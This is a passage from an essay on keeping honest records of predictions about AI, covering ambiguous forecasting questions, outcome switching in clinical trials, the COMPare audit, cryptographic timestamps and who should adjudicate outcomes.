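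LEAP's 10% is therefore hard to interpret. In their written reasons, some panellists ruled out 2027 on Clay's rules alone, so the median mixes views about AI with views about how quickly a prize committee works. Panellists with high forecasts also tended to read "substantially assist" as any meaningful help, while those with low forecasts read it more strictly. A tenth of the experts gave about 45% or more for 2027. They will score much worse than Mayland on this question, though they may have had a better sense of what AI was about to do.

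"Substantially assist" also requires five mathematicians from the relevant field to agree that the AI's part was original, important and unlikely to have been possible without AI. Alpöge says he steered the search himself and credits Claude with a crucial late suggestion, which would probably satisfy a panel. But Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, has a 940-page manuscript on a different route. Masullo says it is far from ready, but the panel would have to decide whether he or someone else would have found a proof without AI.

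Other forecasting sites have asked about the same kind of event in different words. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires an AI "operating independently" and a proof in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. When 17 people had answered, their median date was December 2035. Alpöge's steering seems to disqualify the Riemann proof. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) attributes the Navier–Stokes proof to an internal system, but people directed the agents, so an adjudicator could reasonably rule either way.

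Another Metaculus question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), stood at 38% in November 2025. Since Navier-Stokes came first, the Riemann proof matters here only if "solved" means accepted by the Clay Institute and the Institute accepts the Riemann proof first. "By AI" is also open to argument. *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (Stan, 2026) reports a dispute over the result with mathematicians who had published machine-checkable proofs. *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026) reports rumours about the origins of OpenAI's proof and the company's denial of all the allegations.

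Mantic's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*, apparently copied from the prediction market Manifold, allows people to design, train and prompt the AI. It requires a peer-reviewed paper or "an officially accepted CMI submission" as evidence. But the Clay Institute (CMI) takes no direct submissions, according to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), so in practice only a peer-reviewed paper can settle the question. *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, by clearthis and Caracoa, had a deadline of July 2025. Forecasters gave it a 1% chance, and both proofs came more than a year after the deadline.

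The table applies each question's wording to the facts as of early December 2026.

| Question | Riemann proof | Navier-Stokes proof | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, by 2027 | Too late for Clay's two-year wait | Too late for Clay's two-year wait | Almost certainly no |
| LEAP, by 2030 | Could count if published by the end of 2028 | Could count if published by the end of 2028 | Open |
| Metaculus, independent AI | Probably fails, because Alpöge steered | Arguable, and needs a journal | Open |
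| isinlor, next problem | Second to be announced | First, if AI gets the credit | Yes on announcement, undecided on Clay's acceptance |
| Mantic, before 2030 | Needs a paper, and steering may exceed "prompting" | Needs peer review | Open |
| clearthis and Caracoa, before July 2025 | Too late | Too late | No |

### A misreported question and a stale starting figure

LEAP also asked its panel about three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, compresses years of research into days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

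The survey had actually asked what percentage of LEAP's own panellists would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. Readers objected that the closest of three scenarios might still not be a good match, so a vote for "rapid" would not mean that AI was writing prize-worthy novels. They also objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. The pseudonymous blogger titotal published a post explaining this second problem in detail, and the institute corrected the report, which now gives 23% as the expected share of panellists.

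Two experts can both answer 23% and hold very different beliefs. One may be certain that the panel will split, with 23% choosing "rapid", and so think that "rapid" has almost no chance of getting the most votes. The other may think there is a 23% chance that progress will be so obviously rapid that everyone chooses "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will.

The organizers sensibly asked about votes because they can count them in 2030, whereas nobody could directly measure whether the world had entered a "rapid scenario". They made their mistake when they summarized the answers, and could have avoided it by publishing the question's exact wording beside every number.

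A revenue question in AI Digest's 2025 survey mistakenly included an outdated starting figure. The question asked for the combined annualized revenue (the current rate of sales scaled up to a full year) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. It gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part dated from August 2024. Epoch AI later calculated that the figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion.

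The median forecaster expected revenue to grow to about 3.4 times the figure given. Applying that multiple to $6.4 billion gives nearly $22 billion, which would have closed about 40% of the gap. Epoch AI's estimate of the effect is smaller, because many forecasters who explained their reasoning assumed that revenue would double or triple, which gives at most $19.2 billion. By either estimate, most of the miss came from forecasters failing to foresee that revenue would grow almost fivefold in a year. But judging these forecasters by the result requires separating their error from the error the survey introduced.

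Some respondents may also have forecast total sales for the year, which would be lower than the annualized rate when sales are rising. Of the 33 who gave reasons, nine clearly meant annualized revenue, two clearly meant total revenue for the year, and the other 22 didn't make clear which they meant.

### Why "likely" cannot be scored

Many public predictions have a date and a clear event but give the probability only in words. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant a probability of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

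No attack came, so a forecast of 20% would get a Brier score of 0.04 and one of 80% would get 0.64. Whoever converts the phrase into a number therefore largely decides whether the analysts did well. Brundage had the same problem with forecasts he made before 2017, because he could not calculate a Brier score without first putting numbers on his earlier confidence. He suggested having other people do this to reduce bias, but the score would then partly measure how they interpreted his wording.

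Record keepers should ask a prediction's author for a number while the outcome is still unknown. If the author declines, they should group the prediction with the other vague statements and leave it unscored.

### The cost of precision

In January 2028, LEAP will probably have to record that AI did not help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027. That record would be correct under the question's criteria, but it would badly mislead anyone who read only the headline. Precise criteria also reward forecasters for reading them closely. Mayland found the two-year wait "super satisfying" because it let him lower his forecast almost to zero. His careful reading was admirable, but readers can learn almost nothing about AI from his 2% forecast.

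A precise measure can move in the opposite direction from what it is meant to track. LEAP asked what share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine would be "AI-engaged" in 2030, and some panellists understood the method to rely on abstracts. Several of them gave low numbers because they expected AI to become as ordinary as the computer and authors to stop mentioning it. If they are right, the measured share could fall because nearly everyone is using AI.

 

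The keepers can limit this problem by writing two or three entries for one claim. For the Millennium problems, the first entry could ask whether the Lean organizations would endorse, by the end of 2027, a proof credited at least partly to AI. That entry would have resolved to yes on 21 November 2026. A second could ask whether three out of five named mathematicians would call the AI's part essential, and a third whether the Clay Institute would award a prize by 2035. Readers could then see which parts of the claim had come true. The three outcomes are closely related, though, so the keepers should not count them as three independent successes.

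Authors can catch many problems before publication by asking a few people to apply the draft criteria to invented outcomes. For a question about AI and mathematics, these might include a result the AI reached with a person steering it, a result for which two groups dispute the credit, and a proof that a computer has accepted but nobody yet understands. All three situations occurred within three months in 2026.

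### From a vague claim to an entry

Suppose a technology columnist writes that "robotaxis will soon take over from human drivers". LEAP asked its panel a similar question, and FRI's interview with Mayland covers many of the details that need settling.

**Claim.** "Take over" could refer to private cars, lorries or taxis, in one city or everywhere. The keepers ask the columnist, who says she means trips booked through ride-hailing apps in the United States. The claim becomes "driverless cars will provide a large share of US ride-hailing trips".

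**Measure and conditions.** LEAP counted vehicles at Level 4 or above on the engineering body SAE's scale. Level 4 cars drive themselves within set limits. Mayland checked whether SAE was likely to change the definition. The keepers guard against a change by saving the current definition and using it throughout. They also decide that a trip with a safety driver on board does not count. They treat a government ban as making the forecast wrong rather than void, because the columnist is predicting what will happen on the roads, including the effects of regulation.

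**Threshold and deadline.** The columnist defines "a large share" as 20% and "soon" as the last quarter of 2030. Naming a quarter rather than just a year matters when growth is fast. If the share doubles every year, the figure for the last quarter will be about 25% higher than the average for the whole year.

**Current value.** LEAP gave its panel a figure of 0.27% for the last quarter of 2024. Mayland's forecast of 17.3% for 2030 equals that figure doubled every year for six years, so a starting share twice as high would have doubled his forecast. The figure is now two years old and covers only one company, Waymo. The keepers therefore calculate a new figure for all operators, using the same method they will use in 2030.

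**Source, fallback and adjudicator.** Waymo publishes fairly clear data, but Mayland was unsure whether its competitors would. If some operators publish nothing, the adjudicators make a low and a high estimate, and they can still resolve the entry if both fall on the same side of 20%.

**Probability.** The keepers ask for this last, because every change above could alter it. The columnist first says "pretty likely", then 60%.

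| Field | Finished entry |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | Driverless vehicles will provide at least 20% of US ride-hailing trips |
| Measure and version | Completed trips at SAE Level 4 or above, under the definition saved with the entry, divided by all completed ride-hailing trips |
| Threshold | 20.0%, before rounding |
| Deadline | Trips from 1 October to 31 December 2030, using data published by 30 June 2031 |
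| Source of truth | Operators' published trip figures and regulators' data |
| Probability | 60% |
| Conditions | No safety driver in the vehicle; remote assistance allowed; a ban does not void the entry |
| Current value | The keepers' estimate for the latest full quarter, with its date and calculation, added before the author confirms the probability |
| Adjudicator | Three named people with no ties to the author or the operators, by majority vote |
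| Fallback | Low and high estimates if data are missing; void if they fall on opposite sides of 20% |

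## Locking entries and auditing them for switched outcomes

Suppose early in 2031 the figures show driverless vehicles providing 14% of US ride-hailing trips. The columnist who gave a 60% chance that the share would be at least 20% might say she had meant trips in large cities, where it is 25%. Clinical researchers call this *outcome switching*: replacing, dropping, adding or redefining the stated outcome after the fact without saying so. Trial registries keep the original outcomes, so outsiders can count how often this happens.

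### How often trials change their outcomes

Chen and colleagues examined 559 published trials. Four were unregistered, 92 were registered only after the study ended, and 74 were registered with a missing or unclear primary outcome. Of the remaining 389, 130 (33.4%) had changed a primary outcome. So only 46% of the 559 trials had a clear primary outcome that was registered before the study ended and matched the one in the paper.

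In 66 of the 130 trials, the registered primary outcome was missing from the paper or no longer primary. Another 40 papers had a new primary outcome, 17 measured the outcome at a different time, and seven swapped a primary outcome with a secondary one. Trials with a change reported treatment effects 16% larger, on average, than trials without one. We would expect this if investigators were picking flattering outcomes, but Chen and colleagues could not examine the investigators' reasons. The gap also shrank to about 4%, which could easily be chance, when they left out trials that compared more than two groups.

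Investigators did worse during the pandemic. Kapp, Esmail and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials*, examined 251 reports of drug trials. Investigators had registered only 56% of the trials before recruiting patients. In 104 trials, or 49% of those the team could compare, the reported primary outcome differed from the registered one, and only 16 of those reports disclosed the change. Journals later published 78 of the reports that had first appeared as preprints, but most aspects of the reporting hardly improved after peer review.

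Prieto and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 89 articles, which found that about a third of studies (between 29% and 37%) changed a primary outcome and 50% to 75% changed a secondary outcome. Individual surveys vary far more, from 14% to 100%, partly because they count different things. *Outcome switching in randomized controlled oncology trials reporting on surrogate endpoints* (Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, 2017) found changes in 39 of 216 cancer drug trials (18%), but about half of these were minor, such as a reworded outcome. Perhaps surprisingly, changes were less common in company-funded trials (11 of 112) than in trials with non-profit funding (9 of 41).

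Some changes to outcomes don't favour the investigators. Pellat, Boutron and Ravaud (2022), in *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer*, found changed primary outcomes in 23 of 101 trials, none of which mentioned the change. They could work out the effect of 16 changes, of which only six favoured a statistically significant result. Prieto and colleagues cite a larger set in which 54 of 82 changes did. Some investigators are probably just careless, but readers can't tell which ones when nobody declares the change.

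Vague entries make switching look rarer than it is. Prieto and colleagues describe a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of "bleeding". The treatment cut the odds of bleeding by 77% under one definition and by 6% under another, and the 6% reduction was indistinguishable from chance. If the investigators had registered only "bleeding", they could have reported whichever definition they liked without an auditor finding a change. Pellat and colleagues put trials with imprecise entries in a separate category, and Chen and colleagues excluded them. An audit of a record that accepted only vague predictions could therefore find a switching rate of zero.

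### The COMPare audit

Most studies of outcome switching come out long after the papers they criticise, but Ben Goldacre's group at the University of Oxford tried to get faulty papers corrected as they appeared. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials published between 19 October and 30 November 2015 in five leading medical journals: *The New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), *The Lancet*, the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA), the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) and *Annals of Internal Medicine*. All five were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines under which authors should report every outcome they specified in advance and explain any change.

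For each trial, one researcher looked for a protocol dated before the trial began. If there was none, the researcher used the registry's stored history to find the last version of the entry from before the trial began. The researcher listed every outcome in that document, searched the paper and its appendices for each one, and noted any new outcome that the authors had not declared as new. A second researcher checked the work, and a senior academic then repeated it. If the authors had declared a change, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported, whatever the reason. Checking each trial took between one and seven hours.

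The papers correctly reported 76% of the 97 primary outcomes and 55% of the 818 secondary ones. They also contained 365 undeclared new outcomes, an average of more than five per trial. Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) needed a correction. That percentage overstates the problem, because one missing secondary outcome was enough to require a correction. Thirteen trials (19%) left out a primary outcome altogether.

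The team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, listing the discrepancies without speculating about motives. The journals published 23 of the letters (40%). *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days, while *Annals* and the BMJ put all seven of theirs online. NEJM and JAMA rejected all 31 they received.

NEJM's editors replied that any interested reader could compare the documents, but the comparison had taken a trained team up to seven hours. JAMA's editors said that registry errors were more the responsibility of the people who ran the registry. Both journals cited lack of space, although the papers had included hundreds of undeclared outcomes. The editors of *Annals* wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". They were right that investigators sometimes discover a better measure partway through a trial, but Goldacre and colleagues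 had no objection to declared changes.

In a companion paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) examined the responses of the 20 research teams that replied to the published letters. They found inaccurate or problematic statements in nearly all the replies. One team argued that it had fixed its outcomes in time because it did so before seeing which patients had received which drug. But that trial had several conflicting sets of outcomes filed in different places, so the investigators could always point to one that matched what they reported. Some researchers in other teams said the public should simply trust them.

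Goldacre's group was one side of this argument, so its count of the other side's mistakes deserves some caution. But the group posted its working for every trial online, where the editors and investigators could check it, and learned of only two errors among 756 discrepancies. The group also added two outcomes to its own study after writing the protocol, and said so in the paper.

A prediction record should have a single official copy of each entry, so that nobody can choose between versions later. Its keepers' promise to publish every result should also cover audit findings, since well-regarded journals refused to publish most of the corrections they received.

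### Switched outcomes in AI predictions

An investigator who switches an outcome is changing their own plan. With AI predictions, the company that runs the measure can change the outcome, and so can the people who decide how the prediction turned out.

AI Digest's 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would report, by the end of that year, a system with a risk score of "High" or above for persuasion before safeguards. The median respondent gave a 40% chance. Persuasion was one of four risks OpenAI rated under its 2023 framework. On 15 April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the four categories with three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected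 that persuasion was missing even from the framework's second list, which covers risks that need more research.

In May, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, announced that the question would resolve as ambiguous. They quoted OpenAI's explanation that it would handle persuasion in other ways, such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigning. Epoch AI duly listed the question as void at the end of the year. (Binksmith and colleagues had expected to void a question on biological and chemical weapons too, but it ended up as a yes.)

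Read literally, though, the answer to the persuasion question was no, because the question was whether OpenAI would *report* such a score, and OpenAI had not. Someone who had given it 5%, on the theory that companies drop awkward measures, would have scored well if it resolved as no and got nothing if it was voided. Those who had tried to forecast how persuasive AI would become would have had good reason to object to a no. Either ruling is defensible, and a fallback in the entry would have settled the matter. The same question on Metaculus, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024), had a forecast of 52% in December 2024. In July 2026 its page still showed a forecast of 15% and no resolution.

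OpenAI dated the new framework and included a change log, so it did not hide the switch. But Fortune (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. An auditor should therefore compare the two full documents rather than rely on a company's own list of changes.

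Benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare AI models, can change too. The survey's question on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, asked for the best average score on "the original 7" tasks, where 0 means no improvement on the starting code and 1 matches an expert's solution. The median forecast was 1.1 and the official result was 1.13, but Epoch AI mentions in an appendix that the result covers only five of the seven tasks. The estimated maximum scores it gives for the seven tasks average 1.82. For five tasks, that average could be anywhere from 1.54 to 2.03, depending on which two are missing. The forecast and the result are therefore on different scales, so nobody can say how close the forecast was.

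The organizers were more careful with Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks. They expected its creators to update it, so they tied the question to the 40 tasks in the original paper. Even so, the winning result, from Anthropic, covered only 39, of which its model solved 32 (82%). Including the missing task would have put the score between 80% and 82.5%. The median forecast was 62%, so the omission made no practical difference. An auditor should make this kind of comparison before calling a change serious.

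The research group METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task (measured by how long it takes a person) that the model can complete at a given success rate. METR revised its set of tasks after the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had published predictions based on the old one. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) adjusts for the revision, but the curve the group had published in 2025 also contained an error. The paper reports that progress was 1.04 times the predicted pace measured against the corrected curve, and 0.66 times measured against the published one. A record should likewise report results against both curves, with the published curve as the official entry, because otherwise forecasters could excuse a failed forecast by finding an error in it afterward.

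The term most open to redefinition is probably artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* graphs the date by which Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's founders, has thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive. The date starts at 2070, as of 2018, falls to 2027, and rises again to the end of 2030. But he was not always forecasting the same thing. The figure from 2020 was for a "point of no return", and one from 2023 was for when AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. The 2070 figure is a guess at what he would have said, based on his 30% chance of human-machine parity by 2040. The group published the quotation or reasoning behind each point, so readers can see where the forecast outcome changed, but anyone who copies only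 the graph will treat every movement as a change of mind.

### Updating a forecast without rewriting the old one

People should update their forecasts when they learn something. An honest update adds a new, dated forecast and leaves the old one in place to be judged right or wrong. For example, someone who forecast that something would happen by 2027 can update by saying "I now think 2030." Saying "by 2027 I meant that it would be under way by then" instead changes what the old forecast meant.

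The AI Futures Project has mostly left its old forecasts visible when publishing new ones. Its *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. Co-author Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was already 2028 at that point. He moved it to the end of 2029 in August, "around 2030" in November and December 2030 the following January. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for AI that a company would sooner keep than its human programmers earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and gives the old date beside the new one. The group also worked with AI Digest on new questions for 2026, in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, and left the 2025 questions unchanged.

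Many readers still misunderstood the revisions. The group set the scenario in 2027 because it considered that the single most likely year of arrival. The most likely year is different from the median, which is the date by which arrival has a 50% chance. Several newspapers compared the old most likely year with a new median and reported a longer delay than the group had announced. The group admits that it had not displayed its old medians prominently. It has since added a paragraph on its uncertainty to the foreword of *AI 2027* and announced the change. Readers today see a caveat that the first readers did not, so a record needs both versions.

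In another update, published on 16 August 2026, the AI Futures Project said that its dates would from then on assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowdown. Earlier documents had implied the opposite, and the forecasters admitted that they had not all been making the same assumption. They were right to say so, but nobody can now be sure what the earlier dates meant. If a government slows AI development in 2027, the forecasters could fairly set aside their new dates but not their old ones.

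Survey organizers can make an entry harder to interpret by changing its background information while people are still answering. AI Digest's survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. In that time OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the best known score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 2% to 24%. By the end of 2024, that score had already passed the median pre-announcement forecast for the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, the organizers also updated the survey's reference figures several weeks after it opened, so for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, early respondents probably started from 55% and later ones from about 72%. Binksmith and colleagues then refused to count the 72%, because OpenAI had taken the best of five attempts. They published separate results for forecasts made before and after the announcement,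 and any record should include separate results when the background information changes.

An *amendment* is a dated, visible change to an entry that leaves the original in place. Prieto and colleagues recommend that investigators who revise their analysis plan show both versions, explain why and when they made the change, and state whether they had already seen results for the treatment groups. The equivalent of that last disclosure for a prediction is to state what the measure showed on the day of the amendment. If the columnist lowers her threshold from 20% to 10% when the share has reached 12%, readers should see all three numbers together.

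The keepers should amend an existing entry only if the change can't affect how the entry resolves, such as when a survey changes its name. Any other change creates a new entry, with a new date and probability. The keepers still resolve the old entry on its original terms, or use its fallback if those terms no longer work. They should accept no amendments after the deadline.

### Timestamps, archives and sealed predictions

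These rules depend on proof of what the original entry contained. A date on the record's own website is weak evidence, because the record's keepers could alter it. They can provide stronger evidence with a *hash*, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing "60%" to "61%" in one entry produces a completely different string. Each night the keepers can compute a hash of the whole record and publish it somewhere they don't control, such as a newspaper or a public blockchain. Anyone with a copy of the record can then recompute the hash and confirm that nothing in the copy has changed since that night.

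A hash shows that an entry changed but not what changed, so the keepers also need a version history in which every saved version of an entry stays public. ClinicalTrials.gov has one, and the COMPare team used it to find out what investigators had planned before their trials began.

Many predictions first appear on pages that other people control and may edit or delete. The team should save these pages to an outside archive, such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, on the day it makes the entry. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Safety Standards* (2026) is a careful copy that includes the time of capture to the second, a link to the Wayback Machine and a hash. But ConductAtlas first captured this document on 9 July 2026, almost two months after OpenAI had last updated it, so the copy can't show what the update changed. The team should save interactive pages too. The AI Futures Project's forecasting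 model used to open with Eli Lifland's assumptions and now opens with Kokotajlo's, so an old link to it leads to a different forecast.

Some forecasters have good reasons to keep a prediction secret for a while. An employee may know about unreleased models, or a forecast about a cyberattack may give somebody the idea for one. These forecasters can use a *cryptographic commitment*, which works like a sealed envelope. The forecaster adds a long random string to the text of the prediction, computes a hash of the two together and publishes only the hash. Later the forecaster reveals the text and the random string, and anyone can check that they produce the published hash. Without the random string, outsiders who knew all the wording except a whole-number percentage could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched.

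A sealed prediction proves that a text existed on a certain date, but not that it was the only one its author sealed. Someone could seal ten predictions, each naming a different year from 2027 to 2036 as the year AI first wins a Nobel Prize, then reveal only the correct one. A computer could prepare thousands of sealed predictions in well under a second.

The keepers can prevent most of this by accepting sealed predictions only from people whose identity they have checked, and only one per person per question. The record should show from the start how many predictions each person has sealed and when each must be opened. If someone doesn't open a prediction by its date, the keepers publish that fact and count the prediction as a miss. A determined cheat could still recruit nine friends to seal predictions for the other nine years, but those friends would then have bad records.

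### Earthquake forecasting as a precedent

Seismologists already run something close to a locked prediction record, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP). It began in California in 2007 and later added testing centres in New Zealand, Japan and Europe. It is a closer precedent than trial registration in one respect, because seismologists, like most AI forecasters, have to wait for events they neither cause nor measure themselves.

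Before a test begins, the centre fixes the region, the period, the range of magnitudes, the statistical tests and the earthquake catalogue it will check forecasts against. It divides the region into small cells, and forecasters state how many earthquakes they expect in each. Many hand over the computer program that makes their forecasts, and the centre runs it for them, so they can't adjust a forecast after an earthquake. A seismologist who improves a program enters it as a new one, so the old program's results don't count towards it. Agencies often revise an earthquake's magnitude, so the centre also needs to save the version of the catalogue it used.

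An AI record could do the same with forecasts that come from a program. The keepers could save a copy of the AI Futures Project's model, for instance, and run it on new data every three months. Comparing the result with the group's latest forecast would show how much of any change came from new evidence and how much from revisions to the model.

CSEP's methods suit earthquakes better than AI. Small earthquakes happen constantly, and seismologists agree on how to measure them. AI has no comparable catalogue of events. Benchmarks are the closest substitutes, but the best models often reach the top of the scale within a year or two. In AI, the methods will therefore work best for regularly published numbers, such as company revenue, and will help little with predictions about AGI.

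### An audit procedure

An audit of an AI record has to compare each original entry with the author's later account of it, since forecasters may misremember or reinterpret what they predicted. It also has to compare the entry with the keepers' ruling, since the organizers in the RE-Bench case accepted a different measure. People who don't work for the record should therefore carry out the audit once a year.

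1. **Draw the sample.** The auditors take 200 entries at random from those that fell due during the year, and add every entry that the keepers amended or declared void.
2. **Recover the original.** They get the first version of each entry from an outside archive and check it against the published hash.
3. **Compare.** Two auditors, working separately, compare the original with the keepers' ruling and with anything the author has since said about the prediction in public. They check the event, measure, threshold, deadline, conditions and probability. A third auditor settles disagreements.
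4. **Classify.** Each entry is unchanged, openly amended, switched, or too vague to tell.
5. **Check who gained.** For each switched entry, the auditors work out the result under both versions and note whether the change helped the author.
6. **Publish.** The author and the keepers get 14 days to reply. The auditors then post all their findings, worksheets and replies, whether or not anyone agrees with them.

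Every year, the auditors should publish the rates below and the number of entries each is based on. Readers can compare these rates with the figures from trials, though the definitions won't match exactly.

| Rate to publish | Figure from clinical trials |
|---|---|
| Entries made after the outcome was known | 16.5% of trials registered after completion (Chen and colleagues) |
| Entries too vague to audit | 13.2% with a missing or unclear primary outcome (Chen and colleagues) |
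| Entries with a changed outcome | 33.4% (Chen and colleagues); 49% for COVID-19 drugs (Kapp and colleagues) |
| Changes that the author or keepers disclosed | 15% (Kapp and colleagues); none of 23 (Pellat and colleagues) |
| Changes that helped the author | 6 of 16 (Pellat and colleagues); 54 of 82 (Prieto and colleagues) |
| Corrections published, and the delay | 40%, after a median of 99 days (Goldacre and colleagues) |
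| Errors found in the audit itself | 2 of 756 discrepancies (Goldacre and colleagues) |
| Void entries, by who ended or changed the measure | No direct equivalent |

The last rate matters because a company that stops publishing a measure voids every open prediction that depends on it. Readers should know if one company accounts for most of the void entries.

The work would take a manageable amount of time. COMPare's checks took one to seven hours per trial, with nearly 14 planned outcomes per trial on average, or about four to 31 minutes per outcome. At that rate, two people could each check 200 single-outcome entries in about 30 to 200 hours combined. Searching for authors' later statements would take longer, but language models could do much of it.

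## Deciding what happened

An entry can be hard to resolve even when an audit finds it unaltered. Someone has to read the criteria, weigh the evidence and choose yes, no or void, and two careful people can disagree.

### How much one judge can matter

In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones. Six and a half years later, Levermore (2023), of the think tank Rethink Priorities, checked 32 of them, from folding laundry to writing a hit song. The researchers had estimated how many years it would take for each milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could reach it in under a year if it chose to. Levermore couldn't know what labs could have done, so he counted a milestone only if somebody had publicly reached it. Because a feasible milestone might still take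 up to a year to reach, he scored the forecasts as of 5.5 years after the survey.

He turned the median answers into probabilities by rounding down. The researchers gave AI a 10% chance of translating as well as a bilingual person within three years and a 50% chance within seven. A straight line between those points gives about 35% at 5.5 years, but he used 10%. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine of the 32 milestones by then and judged that AI had reached ten. Their Brier score was 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

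Levermore made the rulings alone and changed two after readers disputed several. He had first counted *StarCraft* as a yes because an AI had beaten professional players, but the criterion required beating the best players, so he changed it to no. He changed another milestone, an AI that can explain its moves in a game, to yes after playing Scrabble with ChatGPT. The number of milestones counted as yes stayed at ten, but the Brier score rose from 0.19 to 0.21.

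The *StarCraft* ruling did not affect the score, because a 50% forecast has a penalty of 0.25 either way. The forecast for explaining moves was 10%, so a yes ruling raised its penalty from 0.01 to 0.81. This raised the researchers' average penalty over 32 milestones by 0.025, which removed two-fifths of their lead over someone who always says 50%.

Levermore's 90% interval for the number of milestones reached was 7 to 15. If all the doubtful rulings concerned milestones with a 10% forecast, the Brier score could range from 0.14 to 0.34. He also warned that labs might have reached some milestones in private, and that accuracy over five years may be weak evidence of accuracy over forty. His conclusion that the experts did "a fairly good job" is plausible, but a second judge's rulings could have reversed it.

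### Who should decide

Forecasters know what they meant, and letting them grade themselves takes little effort. Brundage graded his own predictions, and the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the coming year and grades them in the next edition. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The success rate is 48% if only full hits count, or 57% with half credit for partial hits.

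The State of AI Report never edits the original wording of its predictions, publishes a reason for every grade, and sensibly advises readers to treat the partial grades "with appropriate suspicion". For 2025 it recorded two hits, five partials and three misses, so its success rate is 20% if only hits count and 45% if each partial counts as half a hit. One of the hits was a prediction that a Chinese lab would overtake the American labs on "a major leaderboard". According to the report's scorecard, a Chinese model led one leaderboard for web development but did not lead overall. The wording allows a hit, but a stricter judge might have called it partial. The report also gave a partial to a prediction that opposition to data centres would sway some of the November 2026 elections, although it published the grade before anyone had voted. An outside judge would probably have left that prediction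 open.

The person who wrote a question knows what it was supposed to measure and has less reason than the forecaster to favour one answer. But question writers make mistakes too. AI Digest's 2025 survey asked for the best score on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks. Epoch AI published its analysis with a result of 66.3%, which was later corrected to 72.6%. The median forecast was 60%, so the correction doubled the error from 6.3 points to 12.6. It also put the best AI just above, rather than below, the 72.4% that Binksmith and colleagues give for computer science students. Manifold's market on the same question, *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, divided the possible answers into ranges. The correction moved the result from the 60–70% range to the 70–80% range, so a different group of bettors won.

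When a record's own staff decide what happened, they can apply the same standards to every entry, and readers know who is responsible. Kalshi, an American prediction market, works this way. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a Kalshi market on how many people watched the 2025 Oscars, which was to resolve when a major news outlet published a figure. *The New York Times* published one within minutes and a higher one the next day, but Kalshi kept the first. AI Digest, by contrast, accepted a correction. Either policy can work, but the staff should choose theirs before they know whom it will help.

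An outside panel is the most independent option, if its members have nothing to gain. The prediction market Polymarket sends disputes to a vote among holders of the cryptocurrency UMA, who may also have bet on the outcome. In March 2025, people who had bet that Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States pushed for a yes ruling, although voters had rejected the same argument in February. They chose a time when Polymarket's employees were out of the office, and won. Astral Codex Ten considers this the one case in its list where the voting system broke down, rather than producing a debatable answer.

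A small paid panel with no bets on the outcome seems best for resolving AI predictions that take judgement. The staff can resolve those that only require looking up a number.

### Hiding whom a ruling helps

Clinical researchers have a related problem when a doctor who hopes a new drug works must decide whether a patient's dizzy spell was a stroke. In many trials, investigators send such cases to a committee of specialists after removing anything that shows which treatment the patient received. Removing this information is called *blinding*, and it keeps the committee from favouring the drug, even unconsciously.

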